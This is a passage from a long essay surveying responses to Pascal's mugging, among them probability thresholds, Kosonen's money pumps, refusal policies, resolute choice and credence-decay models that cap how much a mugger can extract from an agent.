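At one deal a second for 60 years, the threshold is about 1 in 1.9 billion. When the deals cost money, wealth may set the limit instead of time. Branwen's agent can afford only 50 payments, so it should ignore any chance below 1 in 50. If the mugger asks for 1 unit at a time instead of 20, the agent can make 1,000 payments, and the threshold drops to 1 in 1,000. Splitting the payments therefore helps the mugger, but a credence of one in a quadrillion is still far below the threshold.

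Sotala concedes that 1 is probably too high a cut-off, since people who followed the rule would not wear seat belts. When the probability of success in each deal multiplied by the number of deals is exactly 1, and the number of deals is large, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. An agent following the rule could therefore ignore events that are more likely than not to happen. With a cut-off of 0.001, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Sotala suggests that each agent choose a cut-off according to its attitude to risk, but says he is stuck on how to choose it. A commenter replies that picking a lower number is just declaring the mugging solved.

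The same commenter imagines a catastrophe so bad that preventing it would outweigh everything else. A person who lives 80 years would ignore it if it struck every 80.01 years, but would focus entirely on preventing it if it struck every 79.99 years. Someone points out that lifespans are uncertain, so concern could fade gradually instead of stopping at 80 years. But if the event is terrible enough, this only moves the jump to a lower frequency.

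It is also unclear whose deals to count. Sotala asks whether the rule should cover one life or the whole species. Eight billion people each making one deal a second for 60 years would make about 1.5 × 10^19 deals, which would put Branwen's mugger well above the threshold. A selfish agent has a reason to count only its own deals, but an agent that cares about strangers doesn't, because it values a success equally, whoever makes the deal.

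### How a threshold handles the mugger's tactics

The figures here follow from the definitions and don't come from a published source. Suppose the agent ignores any probability below 10^-8 and judges each request separately.

Repetition still works on this agent whenever its credence is above the threshold. Below the threshold, a mugger who either has his powers or lacks them gains nothing by repeating himself, because his promises are either all true or all false.

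The threshold limits escalation if the agent's credence falls as promises grow. If its credence in a promise of R units is 1/√R, a promise of 10^16 units has a probability of exactly 10^-8, the threshold, and the agent ignores any larger promise. It therefore never expects more than 100 million units from one request, whereas without the threshold its expected reward would have no limit. This is a real improvement, although 100 million units is more than most agents have to lose.

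A mugger can get around the threshold by splitting a large promise into smaller ones. The same agent gives a promise of 10^18 units a chance of 10^-9, which is below the threshold, so it refuses to pay anything. If the mugger instead makes 10,000 promises of 10^14 units, the agent gives each a chance of 10^-7 and an expected reward of 10 million units. It would then pay up to 100 billion units in total, even though the promises add up to the same 10^18 units.

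### What counts as one choice

An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold can still be exploited by someone who bundles unlikely promises. Suppose the threshold is 10^-8, and twenty strangers with unrelated stories each promise the same enormous reward. The agent gives each promise a 10^-9 chance of being kept, so it refuses them one by one. A broker then sells all twenty promises as a package. The chance that at least one pays is almost exactly 2 × 10^-8, which is above the threshold, so the agent includes the reward in its expected-utility calculation and buys the package, even though no single promise has become more believable.

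Harms add up in the same way. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. An agent that considers each disease separately ignores them all, even though it has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one if the diseases are independent. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, likewise objects that what an agent ignores depends on how it describes the world. Kosonen notes that if outcomes are described in enough detail, every outcome falls below the threshold, including ordinary ones.

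One remedy she discusses is to treat outcomes of equal utility as a single outcome. Another, which she calls Tail Discounting, is to order an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small slice of probability at each end. The million diseases are then grouped at the bad end, where their combined probability is much larger than the ignored slice, so the agent eats better.

These remedies specify how to group the outcomes of one choice, but not which choices to consider together. Kosonen reports that Smith and Monton, answering an objection from Yoaav Isaacs, would judge relevantly similar choices collectively. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, which defends discarding small probabilities, similarly treats seat belts as a way to reduce an overall risk, since the chance of death may be negligible on one drive but not over a lifetime of driving. Sotala's rule pools deals with the same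 probability. A reader doubts that an exact match can matter, since car crashes and house fires differ in probability but surely belong in the same calculation.

The grouping may also have to extend to other people. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence stations each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If each operator ignores that chance, nobody fires, although together they would almost certainly stop the asteroid. The operators can avoid this by asking what they can achieve as a group. But then an operator should fire if there are many other stations and do nothing if there are none, even if the others are far away and succeed or fail independently of this one.

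In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao judges each decision by the larger series it belongs to. He argues that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer a series in which they consistently choose the highest expected value. Judging choices together was supposed to rescue Monton's threshold, but here it supports the theory he rejects. Sotala's figures suggest the reply that even a series of 1.9 billion deals may be too short for the long shots to pay off.

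### Accepting pennies to risk ruin

An agent that ignores small chances of loss is vulnerable to the reverse of Pascal's mugging. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen imagines a friend who treats any probability of 1/20 or less as zero. You offer to roll a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, you pay him a penny, and if it lands on 20, he pays you "one bazillion dollars". He thinks he can't lose, so he keeps playing for as long as you like.

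Branwen has the friend lose everything on the fifth roll. The chance of rolling a 20 is about 23 per cent within five rolls and 64 per cent within twenty. On average, the friend collects 19 cents before he is ruined. An ordinary expected-utility agent would refuse the first roll. In general, an agent that faces a risk ε of ruin in each round survives n rounds with probability (1 − ε)^n. When ε is small and n is 1/ε, its chance of ruin is about 63 per cent.

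A commenter on Sotala's post proposes an "Inverse Lottery" to make money from people who ignore small probabilities. Ten thousand people take free tickets. All but one receive $1 and the other has to pay $20,000, so the organiser makes $10,001. Each player loses about a dollar on average, but anyone who ignores chances of 1 in 10,000 expects only to gain a dollar.

Lowering the threshold makes the exploit much slower and more expensive, but Branwen is right that in principle it can't save the friend, because the game works with a die of any size. With a risk of 1 in 2 quadrillion per round and one round a second, reaching a 63 per cent chance of ruin would take about 63 million years. By then, the exploiter would have paid out about $20 trillion in pennies.

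An exploiter could save time by putting many risks into one round. For example, he could offer the agent a penny to draw from an urn of ten quadrillion balls, half of which would ruin it, each in a slightly different way. An agent that judges every outcome separately would ignore all the ruinous ones, because each falls below its threshold, and take the penny. Tail Discounting blocks this version because the ruinous outcomes have a combined probability of one half. Judging all the rounds together blocks the slower version, in which the risks are spread over many rounds, since a planned series of twenty die rolls has a 64 per cent chance of ruin. However, the agent then has to decide how many future rounds to include, and an exploiter has no reason to tell it how many he intends to offer.

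### Kosonen's money pumps

The exploit with the die depends on luck, but Kosonen (2024) argues in *Probability discounting and money pumps* that an agent with a threshold can also be money-pumped, meaning that it pays for something it could have kept for free. This is possible because the agent can violate the independence axiom, under which mixing two prospects with the same third prospect shouldn't reverse their order. Mixing lowers probabilities, so a chance that was above the threshold can fall below it, and the agent may reverse its preference because it now ignores that chance.

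Her structure works with any threshold, but this example uses Monton's threshold and Branwen's credence. An agent holds a ticket with a 40 per cent chance of winning 1,000 units. If the agent wins, a mugger will offer to swap the winnings for a promise of 10 quintillion units. The agent's credence that the mugger will keep the promise is one in a quadrillion, which is above the threshold. The promise is therefore worth 10,000 units in expectation, so the agent knows it will accept.

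Before the draw, however, the chance of both winning and then receiving the mugger's reward is only 0.4 in a quadrillion. The agent ignores this chance, so it regards a ticket that leads to the mugger as worthless. The same ticket without the mugger is worth 400 units. If a dealer offers to keep the mugger away for 1 unit, the agent pays. It could have kept the ticket without paying by turning down both the dealer and the mugger.

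Kosonen considers several responses. In one, the agent chooses whatever looks best at each moment, ignoring later choices. It would then refuse the dealer, but the dealer can reverse the order by starting the agent with the ticket that leads to the mugger's promise and selling it the 1,000-unit ticket for 1 unit. If that ticket wins, the agent swaps the winnings for the promise and ends up with its original prospect minus the fee.

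Such short-sightedness also defeats the purpose of the threshold. Suppose the threshold is just below 1 per cent, and the agent risks a cent for a 1 per cent chance of $10. If it wins, it stakes the $10 on a 1 per cent chance of $10,000, and then the $10,000 on a 1 per cent chance of $10 million. Each gamble passes the threshold, but together they give the agent a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million, which it would have ignored if offered directly.

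A more promising reply is that the agent should make a plan and stick to it. If it resolved to refuse the mugger if the ticket won, it would have no reason to pay the dealer. Kosonen grants that this is tolerable in the first case, but then changes the stakes. Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and the agent has a 98 per cent chance of getting $1. In the remaining 2 per cent of cases, it must choose between nothing and a gamble with a 49 per cent chance of losing $1,000,000 and a 51 per cent chance of gaining $1.

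At the start, the plan to gamble carries a 0.98 per cent chance of disaster, which the agent ignores. The agent therefore treats this plan as a certain dollar and the safe plan as a 98 per cent chance of a dollar. A resolute agent has to choose the plan to gamble and carry it out, however large the loss. Kosonen says no reasonable theory recommends this. The agent would bind itself to the gamble if it could, even with no dealer trying to exploit it.

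A defender can point out that 1 per cent is far too high a threshold. At Monton's figure, the chance of an agent facing that 49 per cent gamble would be only about one in a quadrillion, so the bad plan would be nearly harmless in practice. It still wouldn't be sensible to carry out, though, and Kosonen's objection is about whether the theory's instructions are sensible.

She also tries a rule against paying for any plan the agent could keep for free. It stops the original pump, but in a version with three options the agent pays 2 units for a prospect it could have had for 1. A broader rule against any plan that is identical to another but costs more handles that case. The dealer can get around it by changing the odds very slightly, so that the two plans are no longer identical. Judging similar choices together, as Smith and Monton recommend, doesn't help with these pumps either.

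How much this counts against the threshold depends on how convincing money-pump arguments are. Gustafsson finds the money-pump argument for independence compelling. But Kosonen notes that agents with unbounded utility and no threshold can also be money-pumped, in cases that involve infinitely many possibilities. Her pump against thresholds needs only a few ordinary choices, so it is harder to dismiss.

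She is less troubled by another pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum to raise a probability from just below the threshold to just above it. The agent at least gets something for its money. But a mugger can use this. If the agent thinks his story has a 0.4 in a quadrillion chance of being true, evidence that makes it a quarter more likely raises that chance to Monton's threshold, and the agent goes from paying nothing for his promise to paying whatever he asks.

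Barrington objects that, below the threshold, the agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between risking a bad outcome and risking a far worse one. It also turns down every bet on an event it has excluded, however generous the odds. An agent can use the ignored probabilities to break ties, so that it prefers a free lottery ticket to nothing. Kosonen shows that an agent with this rule still chooses plainly worse options in more complicated cases.

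### Tying the threshold to the limits of evidence

People discussing the question online in October 2025 still disagreed about where to set the threshold, with suggestions ranging from none to a tongue-in-cheek 10 per cent. The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests a figure of about one in a billion. He argues that an agent is already very unsure how much value the world will contain whatever it does, and that a sufficiently improbable prize can be negligible compared with that uncertainty. On this argument, the agent may refuse the mugger but doesn't have to. The threshold also depends on how uncertain the agent is and how much it would give up.

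*An epistemic defense of rounding down*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that evidence about very improbable outcomes is usually too coarse to support one definite probability over another, which sometimes gives an agent good reason to round down to zero. This rule does better than Monton's in Branwen's game, because the odds of a die are known exactly and the agent has no reason to round them. It helps less with a mugger, because evidence that can't distinguish one in a quadrillion from zero can't distinguish it from two in a quadrillion either, so the agent needs a further reason to round down.

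Vipul Razdan's *Bounding the Long Tail*, a preprint posted in January 2026 and since published as an article, offers a more definite rule for designing AI agents. Razdan proposes that an agent should disregard any hypothesis less likely than a complete failure of its own reasoning or perception, through a hardware fault, a hallucination or corrupted software. He suggests that for a well-designed system the probability of such a failure might be 10^-10 or less.

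Razdan argues that no amount of data can make the hypothesis more probable than a malfunction, because a malfunction starts out more probable and could explain any evidence for the hypothesis. If the agent sees the mugger open the sky, for example, it should sooner believe that its cameras are broken.

Razdan's claim holds only if a malfunction would produce the observed evidence about as reliably as the truth would, and a lottery shows why. Suppose the agent reads that ticket 417 has won a draw with a trillion tickets. Before the draw, that ticket had a 10^-12 chance of winning, a hundredth of Razdan's figure for malfunction. But a malfunctioning agent might have read any of the trillion numbers, so it had only about a 10^-12 chance of reading 417. Given what the agent read, a real win is therefore about ten billion times more likely than a malfunction.

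A commenter on Sotala's post had proposed almost the same rule, arguing that among ten billion people at least one is surely living in a complete delusion, so nobody should worry about chances below one in ten billion. Another reader replied that people ignore the possibility of undetectable madness for a different reason: they can't tell what would be a good choice if they were mad. The same objection applies to Razdan's rule. If a malfunction would make paying and refusing equally good or bad, it doesn't affect the comparison between them, however probable it is, and the mugger's much less probable promise can still determine the choice.

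The rule can also make more reliable agents easier to exploit. Razdan suggests that groups can safely consider smaller probabilities than individuals, because a majority is less likely to fail at once. If three independent agents each have a failure chance of 10^-10, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10^-20. Each agent alone would ignore Branwen's mugger, whose promise has a chance of 10^-15, but as a committee they would have to consider his offer and, with unbounded utility, pay.

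Razdan responds to the worry that agents would ignore disasters by saying that most catastrophic risks are far more probable than a realistic malfunction, and that specialised safety analyses can use other thresholds. That may be true of a single nuclear plant, but it doesn't cover an exploiter who pays an agent a penny at a time to accept risks of 10^-11. Razdan leaves sequences of decisions to future work.

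## Refusing as a policy

In *On expected utility, part 2*, Carlsmith distinguished muggings from other long shots partly because they involve an adversary, who, unlike a die or a lottery, responds to how the agent decides. An agent can therefore keep its credences and utilities but consider which rule to follow for everyone who makes such a request, given that the rule affects how many people make one.

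An early commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* worried that if they let infinitesimally unlikely threats control their decisions, anyone could manipulate them with a few big numbers, and "once word gets around, the world will no longer contain acceptable outcomes".

### Guns and bananas

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz centred a 2017 reply to Yudkowsky on this point. He observes that muggers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over cash to someone with a gun. If people also paid muggers who pointed bananas, muggers would point bananas. A stranger who claims magic powers is like the man with the banana, since he has nothing to back up his demand and will try it only if it works on somebody.

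Mowshowitz relies on functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure and considers everything that depends on that output. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its present act causes. A single payment in an empty alley may attract no other muggers, but if others can tell how the agent makes decisions, an agent that would pay there will meet more muggers than one that wouldn't.

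His rule is to ignore the size of a promise when the only evidence for the number is that someone said it. An agent that can check the figures should care more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000, but not if a pamphlet's author just picked the larger number. This rule stops escalation, because the mugger gains nothing by promising more, and the agent answers a repeated request the same way as the first. It is harder to stop a mugger from splitting one large request into many small ones. People accept many small promises on a stranger's word, as when a shopkeeper lets a new customer pay on Friday, so the agent has to decide where the rule begins, and the mugger can then try to make each request small enough that the rule doesn't apply.

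### After the sky opens

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the victim refuses to pay even after the mugger opens a fiery gap in the sky. Mowshowitz would refuse before the display and pay after it. He would still think dreaming, hypnosis or madness likelier than the mugger's claim, but he would pay because the mugger's incentives have changed. Before the display, the mugger could gain $5 by lying, and so could anyone who copied him. Someone who can tear open the sky has put in more than $5 worth of effort and has easier ways to get money. Ordinary liars can't exploit a rule of paying people who can do this.

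A mugger who lies for money profits only if he collects more than his display of power costs him. A conjuror whose trick costs $2, for example, still makes $3 from a $5 payment. The agent should therefore compare the cost of the display with everything it might hand over, not just the first payment, because a mugger who has opened the sky once can ask for another $5 without opening it again. Mowshowitz grants that a being with such powers might lie for some other reason, such as a bet, but he gives this little weight.

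### What the extra muggers cost

Branwen's agent has 1,000 units and, under the acceptance rule, pays 20 for a promise worth 100 in expectation. Suppose that becoming known as a payer would attract enough liars to take all 1,000 units in exchange for worthless promises. A policy of paying would then cost 1,000 units for an expected reward of 100, so an agent that accounts for the effect on other muggers should refuse.

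The mugger can reverse it again by promising 2 quintillion units. If the agent still gives him one chance in a quadrillion, the expected reward is 2,000. If the agent's credence falls as 1/√R, the promise has to grow faster than the loss it must cover. Just over 400 units would have covered the price of 20, but covering the loss of 1,000 takes more than a million. Since the extra muggers can't take more than the agent has, some promise will always outweigh that loss if utility is unbounded and credence decays slowly. If credence falls as 1/R, however, the expected reward stays the same however much he promises, and the loss from attracting liars can be enough to stop him.

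A reader objected that all of Mowshowitz's reasons for refusing concerned the ordinary world, and that without a leverage penalty even a minute chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs anything that happens there. Mowshowitz answered that his decision is also linked to the decisions of people in the other worlds at stake, who reason as he does and may face liars of their own. The losses from a policy of paying would then grow with the number of lives promised. That could restore the case for refusing, but it depends on how many of those people meet liars and how many meet someone telling the truth. When Mennen tried to add up such possibilities, the sum didn't converge.

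Another commenter doubted that muggers would come at all, since nobody in real life goes looking for people who would fall for this story. The commenter added that someone who refused only for fear of attracting liars could compromise by paying until the requests became too large or too frequent. If Branwen's agent paid the first five requests and refused the rest, it would lose at most 100 units in total. But the commenter thought that a person who really valued 3^^^3 lives in proportion to their number would keep looking for more money to pay with, because even a tiny chance that one mugger was genuine would outweigh the cost of attracting frauds.

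### Armstrong's unlosing agents

Stuart Armstrong proposed another kind of policy in 2014. His "unlosing" agent must not accept a loss that brings neither a benefit nor any possibility of one. Its preferences can start out incomplete and circular. Suppose it is in San Francisco and prefers Oakland to San Francisco, San Jose to Oakland, and San Francisco to San Jose. It takes a taxi to Oakland and another to San Jose, then stays there because it notices that a third ride would only return it to San Francisco with less money. If it had looked ahead, it could have stayed in San Francisco from the start.

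The agent repairs its preferences only when a choice could lead to repeated losses. Armstrong expects the agent to resemble an expected-utility maximiser more closely as it faces more choices, but it can avoid these losses without being one from the start. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales rejects the related argument that sophisticated AI systems will probably maximise expected utility because they are unlikely to be exploitable.

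An unlosing agent that looks ahead considers how many muggings it will face. If it expected 3^^^^3 independent muggings, each with a better than 1 in 3^^^^3 chance of paying out, it would pay every time, because the results would average out. If it expected only a few thousand, it could refuse them all. Branwen's agent can afford only fifty payments at odds of one in a quadrillion, so it could refuse too.

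The rule against pointless losses doesn't require the agent to refuse, since each payment buys a possibility of benefit. The agent can refuse because it hasn't yet settled how much such possibilities are worth to it. Armstrong says that, in traditional terms, the agent has a bounded utility function in worlds with few muggings and an unbounded one in worlds with very many. An agent with a fixed, unbounded utility function doesn't have this choice.

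Armstrong's agent also becomes more willing to pay as it expects more muggings, which is odd if it is trying not to be drained. One commenter pointed out that the agent would run out of money long before the 3^^^^3rd payment, unless it was so rich that $5 was negligible. Another noted that the muggings aren't independent, because an agent that misjudges the odds once will probably misjudge them every time. Both points support refusing even when the agent expects a very long series of muggings.

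Repairing preferences along the way can be expensive too. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by more than a dollar. Someone gives it one of the three at random, then two chances to pay $1 for a swap. If it starts with A, it swaps to C and then to B. Whichever item it starts with, it makes two swaps, so it ends up with a random item again and is $2 poorer. Armstrong replied that this is a good reason to break circular preferences early.

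### Better routes to the same reward

Money paid to a mugger can't be spent on anything else. One writer invited people with unbounded utility to send him money in case he was a god. In an online debate about the offer, a commenter argued that an infinite reward, if there is one, is far more likely to come some other way. The commenter suggested gathering information and developing technology, or at least saving the money for a more plausible mugger, but said they might reconsider if the writer spelled out his name in craters on the Moon.

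Suppose Branwen's agent thinks that giving 20 units to a research fund has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the reward the mugger promises. The fund is then a thousand times better value than the mugger. If that chance applies only to a reward of that size, the mugger can outbid the fund by promising more than a thousand times as much, as long as the agent's credence in him doesn't fall. He can't outbid it if the fund has the same advantage for every reward he could name.

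But the agent keeps giving away 20 units at a time, because each donation looks as good as the last. After fifty donations it is as poor as the mugger's victim, with at most a 1 in 20 billion chance of a reward. The mugger could even collect the money by claiming to run the research fund. Changing the recipient doesn't limit the agent's total loss.

The writer who had asked for money complained that a hungry person should be able to decide whether to eat an apple by thinking about the apple, not about which unlikely gods approve of apples. Others replied that the person should eat because eating helps a person survive and pursue any vast reward. But an agent that reasons this way keeps only what helps it pursue the reward and gives away the rest.

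An agent can stop the payments by saving its money for a better mugger. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal described an agent that refuses today because a later mugger might promise far more. Suppose Branwen's agent has 20 units left and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that tomorrow's mugger will promise a million times as much as today's, in a promise it considers only one-tenth as likely to be kept. Paying now is worth 100 units in expectation and waiting is worth 10,000, so it waits. If it faces the same choice every day, it never pays, even though by its own figures paying on any day would have been better than never paying. Yudkowsky's agent is in the same position, because it keeps swapping today's cents for more cents tomorrow and never collects any.

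### Unannounced rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan argue that equally likely rewards for refusing offset the mugger's promise. In their view, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility so that Pascal overlooks its counterparts. For example, Pascal's wallet might grow wings and fly into the mugger's sink if he gives it up, or into his own sink if he keeps it. He has no reason to think either is more likely, so he can ignore both.

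This doesn't require Pascal to ignore every small chance. The mugger objects that Pascal's chance of being knocked out in any quadrillionth of a second is tiny, so by his own reasoning he should ignore each one. The stranger answers that moving away lowers the chance in every such moment and no matching dangers cancel the benefit, so Pascal steps back. Here the argument works better than a threshold, under which he could have ignored the chance in each moment and stayed where he was.

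The mugger's promise is harder to cancel. Bostrom's Pascal, with his credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion, expects 100 happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day. Suppose there might also be an unannounced reward of the same size for refusing. Refusing is then right only if that reward is at least 99 per cent as probable as the mugger's. If the mugger promises 10^30 days and Pascal's credence doesn't change, the two probabilities have to match to within one part in 100 trillion. The larger the promise, the closer the match has to be. Yudkowsky raised this worry about inexact cancelling in *Pascal's Mugging*.

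Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to give either set of possibilities a greater total expected value, though they don't claim he can measure the probabilities exactly. The stranger concedes that if the totals did differ, perhaps Pascal should accept. But they could differ, because the mugger's word could tip the balance towards paying and his interest in a wallet could tip it towards refusing. If his interest in a wallet counts for more, Pascal is safe from this mugger, but a second man can offer Pascal a vast reward for refusing the mugger and paying the second man instead. The balance has to favour refusing for every new story, and one failure may cost Pascal everything he has.

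### Resolute choice

An agent with a policy of refusal also has to stick to it when someone makes an offer. Suppose a viewer would most like to watch one episode of a series and would rather watch none than two, but knows that after one they will want a second. A sophisticated chooser, in the technical sense, predicts this and watches none. A resolute chooser plans to watch one episode and stops after it. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave an influential account of resolute choice in 1990, though philosophers disagree about whether resolute choice requires an ability to commit oneself or a different way of valuing acts that belong to a plan.

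The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a case from Warren Quinn in which such a plan would help. A man wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, yet the highest settings cause agony that no amount of money could make worthwhile. If he were resolute, he could choose a comfortable setting in advance and stop there.

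Unlike Quinn's self-torturer, who would rather be back where he started, the mugged agent prefers where it ends up, because it values the promises it has bought more than the money it has lost. If its policy has no effect on who approaches it, its best plan is to pay all fifty requests. Being resolute would make it carry out that plan, and would help it refuse only if refusing had looked better when it made the plan.

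Fear of attracting liars can produce such a case. Suppose the agent resolves to refuse because a reputation for paying would lose it 1,000 units. A mugger who has never heard of this policy then offers it the usual terms, and nobody else will find out. Paying would now bring an expected net gain of 80 units. The objection to resolute choice is that it makes the agent turn down a bet it now rates as favourable, for the sake of a benefit that refusing can no longer affect.

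A defender can reply that the liars stayed away because the agent refuses even in an empty alley. If they could tell that it would recalculate there, they would not have stayed away. This reply is good only when muggers can predict what the agent will do. The agent could avoid the question by binding itself, for example by handing its money to a trustee with orders to refuse. Eve also needed to bind herself to stop eating Satan's apple.

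An agent that can bind itself to a policy still has to decide which requests the policy covers. If it expects someone to promise 2 quintillion units and would still give him a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the policy with the highest expected utility includes paying him, even though that would attract liars. Mowshowitz avoids this by choosing his rule before anyone makes an offer, when he considers a genuine mugger almost impossible. Hearing the claim raises his credence sharply, but he keeps to the rule. He accepts that this is inconsistent and, like Yudkowsky, blames limited computing power.

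An agent that can foresee the jump in its credence can't defend the rule this way, because it should have allowed for the jump when it made its plan. The policy therefore protects an agent that binds itself to refuse and doesn't recalculate when a mugger names a larger number. If the agent does recalculate, has unbounded utility and lets its credence fall only slowly, the policy only increases how much the mugger must promise to make it pay.

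## Judging requests one at a time or as a series

An agent can also think about a whole series of requests without committing to a policy. Whether this changes what it pays depends largely on whether it sees each request as a fresh gamble, like another roll of a die, or as another stake on a single gamble that this mugger is telling the truth.

The forum post *Pascal's Mugging and One-shot Problems* describes a series of independent gambles. A casino has a die with a googolplex sides, and the agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. The agent gives up 10 paperclips per roll and wins 3^^^^3 if it rolls a 1. Its chance of having won at least once is about 63 per cent after a googolplex rolls and about 86 per cent after two googolplexes. Paying a mugger repeatedly does not raise the chance of winning in this way if every payment depends on the same fact, namely whether the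 mugger has his powers.

The post's author would refuse to roll the die if it were the only decision the agent would ever make. The author also suggests that any finite sequence of decisions can be treated as a single choice between complete plans. This makes no difference by itself to an agent that maximises expected utility, because the expected gains of separate bets add up.

Under some other rules, an agent's decision can depend on how bets are grouped. One commenter proposed choosing the act with the best median result, which the agent is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Such an agent accepts a bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning one paperclip and a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. But if it took two independent bets like this, it would have a 74 per cent chance of losing at least one. The median result would be a loss of 999,999 paperclips, so an agent that considers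 the bets together refuses the pair.

### Planning for tomorrow's muggers

Russell imagines Pascal planning for future muggings in advance and resolving to stick to his plan even if he later changes his mind. The muggers will look different, so he might give one a 10^-12 chance of being honest and another a 10^-20 chance. But he expects to set these credences by conditionalizing. So his credence tomorrow that a mugger is honest will equal his credence today, conditional on meeting a mugger who looks like that. Any offer that will look good tomorrow therefore already looks good today, and his best plan is to accept every such offer.

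Pascal's friend Arnauld points out that Pascal may misjudge the probabilities. Suppose half the muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest, the other half have a 10^-20 chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10^-17. The mugger hears his guess and promises enough happy days that, by that guess, the expected reward is 1.5 days for a wallet worth 1 day.

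If Pascal guesses 10^-16, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 days, which are worth only 0.75 of a day at the average chance, so Pascal should plan to refuse. If he guesses 10^-20, the mugger has to promise 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth 7,500 days at the average chance. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest.

Pascal objects that if his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them. Arnauld answers that real people can judge trustworthiness to some extent, so they should adjust their credences, but they may adjust them by the wrong amount. Allowing for such errors changes how large a promise has to be before Pascal should plan to accept it. He is still vulnerable, because some promises are large enough.

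Planning has so little effect here because Pascal thinks each mugger can grant any finite amount of happiness, which means a mugger's earlier promises don't make his next one harder to keep. This doesn't hold for an agent that doubts how much a mugger can deliver in total.

### Keeping one account for one mugger

The model and figures below follow from the stated assumptions and don't come from a published source. Utility is linear in money. Every reward is due after the last request, so the agent can't learn from broken promises between requests. The mugger keeps his promises in the order he made them until his means run out, and he keeps each one in full or not at all.

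Let S(t) be the agent's credence that the mugger can and will deliver at least t dollars in total.

1. Suppose a request promises r dollars and brings the total promised so far to t. The agent receives this reward only if the mugger can deliver at least t, so the request is worth r × S(t).
2. S can't rise as t grows, because anyone who can deliver two million dollars can also deliver one million. On a graph of S, the value r × S(t) is therefore no larger than the area under the curve between t − r and t.
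3. The areas for successive requests lie side by side without overlapping. The agent pays less than each request is worth, so its payments can't add up to more than the area under S from zero to the total promised.

If an agent with proportional decay judges each request alone, it will pay $20 in pennies for 2,000 promises of $500, though it refuses to pay $20 for a single promise of $1,000,000. Suppose instead that it judges the requests as a series, with S(t) equal to 1/t for any total above a dollar. The first $500 promise is still worth $1. The second brings the total to $1,000 and is worth 50 cents, the third is worth 33 cents, and the hundredth is worth exactly a penny, so the agent stops after 99 payments, having lost 99 cents.

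People often keep small promises and break large ones. A customer may pay for a loaf of bread on Friday but run off with a borrowed car. This is a good reason to trust small promises that fall due one at a time, but it doesn't support judging each request alone in the model, because there the mugger will owe the whole million at once, however he divided it. He needs the same means to pay it, and has the same temptation not to, as if he had promised it in one sentence.

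### What the area comes to

Suppose the agent gives the mugger a one-in-a-million chance of being able to deliver any total up to $1,000,000. Beyond that, its credence falls as a power of the total:

S(t) = q for t up to t₀, and S(t) = q × (t₀/t)^a for larger t,

with q at one in a million and t₀ at $1,000,000. The flat part of the curve contributes q × t₀, or $1, to the area. The rest depends on a.

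| Decay above $1,000,000 | Cap if promises total $10^12 | Cap if promises total $10^18 | Cap with no limit on promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (a = 2) | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Proportional (a = 1) | $14.82 | $28.63 | None |
| Slow (a = 1/2) | $1,999 | $1,999,999 | None |

The mugger can get close to these caps by making many small promises and charging just under what each is worth to the agent, but dividing the promises further won't get him past them. If he makes a million promises of $1,000,000 each, an agent with proportional decay that judges every request alone values each promise at $1 and will pay up to $1 million in total. If it instead counts the promises it already holds, it will pay at most $14.39 in total.

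Splitting still seems to help the mugger a little, but the gain comes from allowing partial payment. Under proportional decay, a single promise of $10^12 is worth only $1 if he must deliver all of it or nothing, whereas a series with the same total can be worth almost $14.82. A mugger who turns out to have only $10 million would pay part of the series and none of the single promise. If he instead promised to deliver as much as he could, up to $10^12, that one promise would be worth $14.82, and splitting it would add nothing.

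With no limit on promises, the area under S equals the agent's expectation of how much the mugger can deliver. The cap is therefore finite only if that expectation is, which in this model requires fast decay. It then equals q × t₀ × a/(a − 1). With q × t₀ at $1, the cap is $2 when a is 2, but $101 when a is 1.01. It also rises in proportion to the agent's initial trust, so an agent that gives every total up to a billion dollars the same one-in-a-million chance can lose up to $2,000 when a is 2.

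Proportional decay puts no finite cap on the total loss, but it makes the money harder to take. The mugger has to promise a total of about 10^49 dollars to take $100, and about 10^440 dollars to take $1,000. He can write either number in a few characters, but each request is worth less than $1 to the agent, so he needs more than a thousand requests to take $1,000.

The leverage penalty is a prior of this kind. According to *Pascal's Mugging*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, it gives a mugger's successive proposals the same expected value. This protects the agent if each proposal replaces one that the agent refused. If the agent accepts each proposal and the promises accumulate, every tenfold increase in the total promised adds another 0.9 of a life in expected value.

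The agent's credence also has to keep falling quickly however large the promises get. Suppose it does so except for a 1 in 10^30 chance that the mugger has unlimited power. While promises stay below $10^16, that chance adds at most about a trillionth of a cent to the area. But promises totalling $10^33 raise the cap by $1,000, and larger promises raise it without limit. Counting the requests together doesn't remove this difficulty, which Baumann's advice to Pascal also faced.

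The agent must also know which muggers' promises to add together. As with a ceiling on utility, muggers who share a story share one cap, and each unrelated story gets a new one. If the cap is $2, a hundred strangers with unrelated stories could take up to $200.

### Looking back and looking ahead

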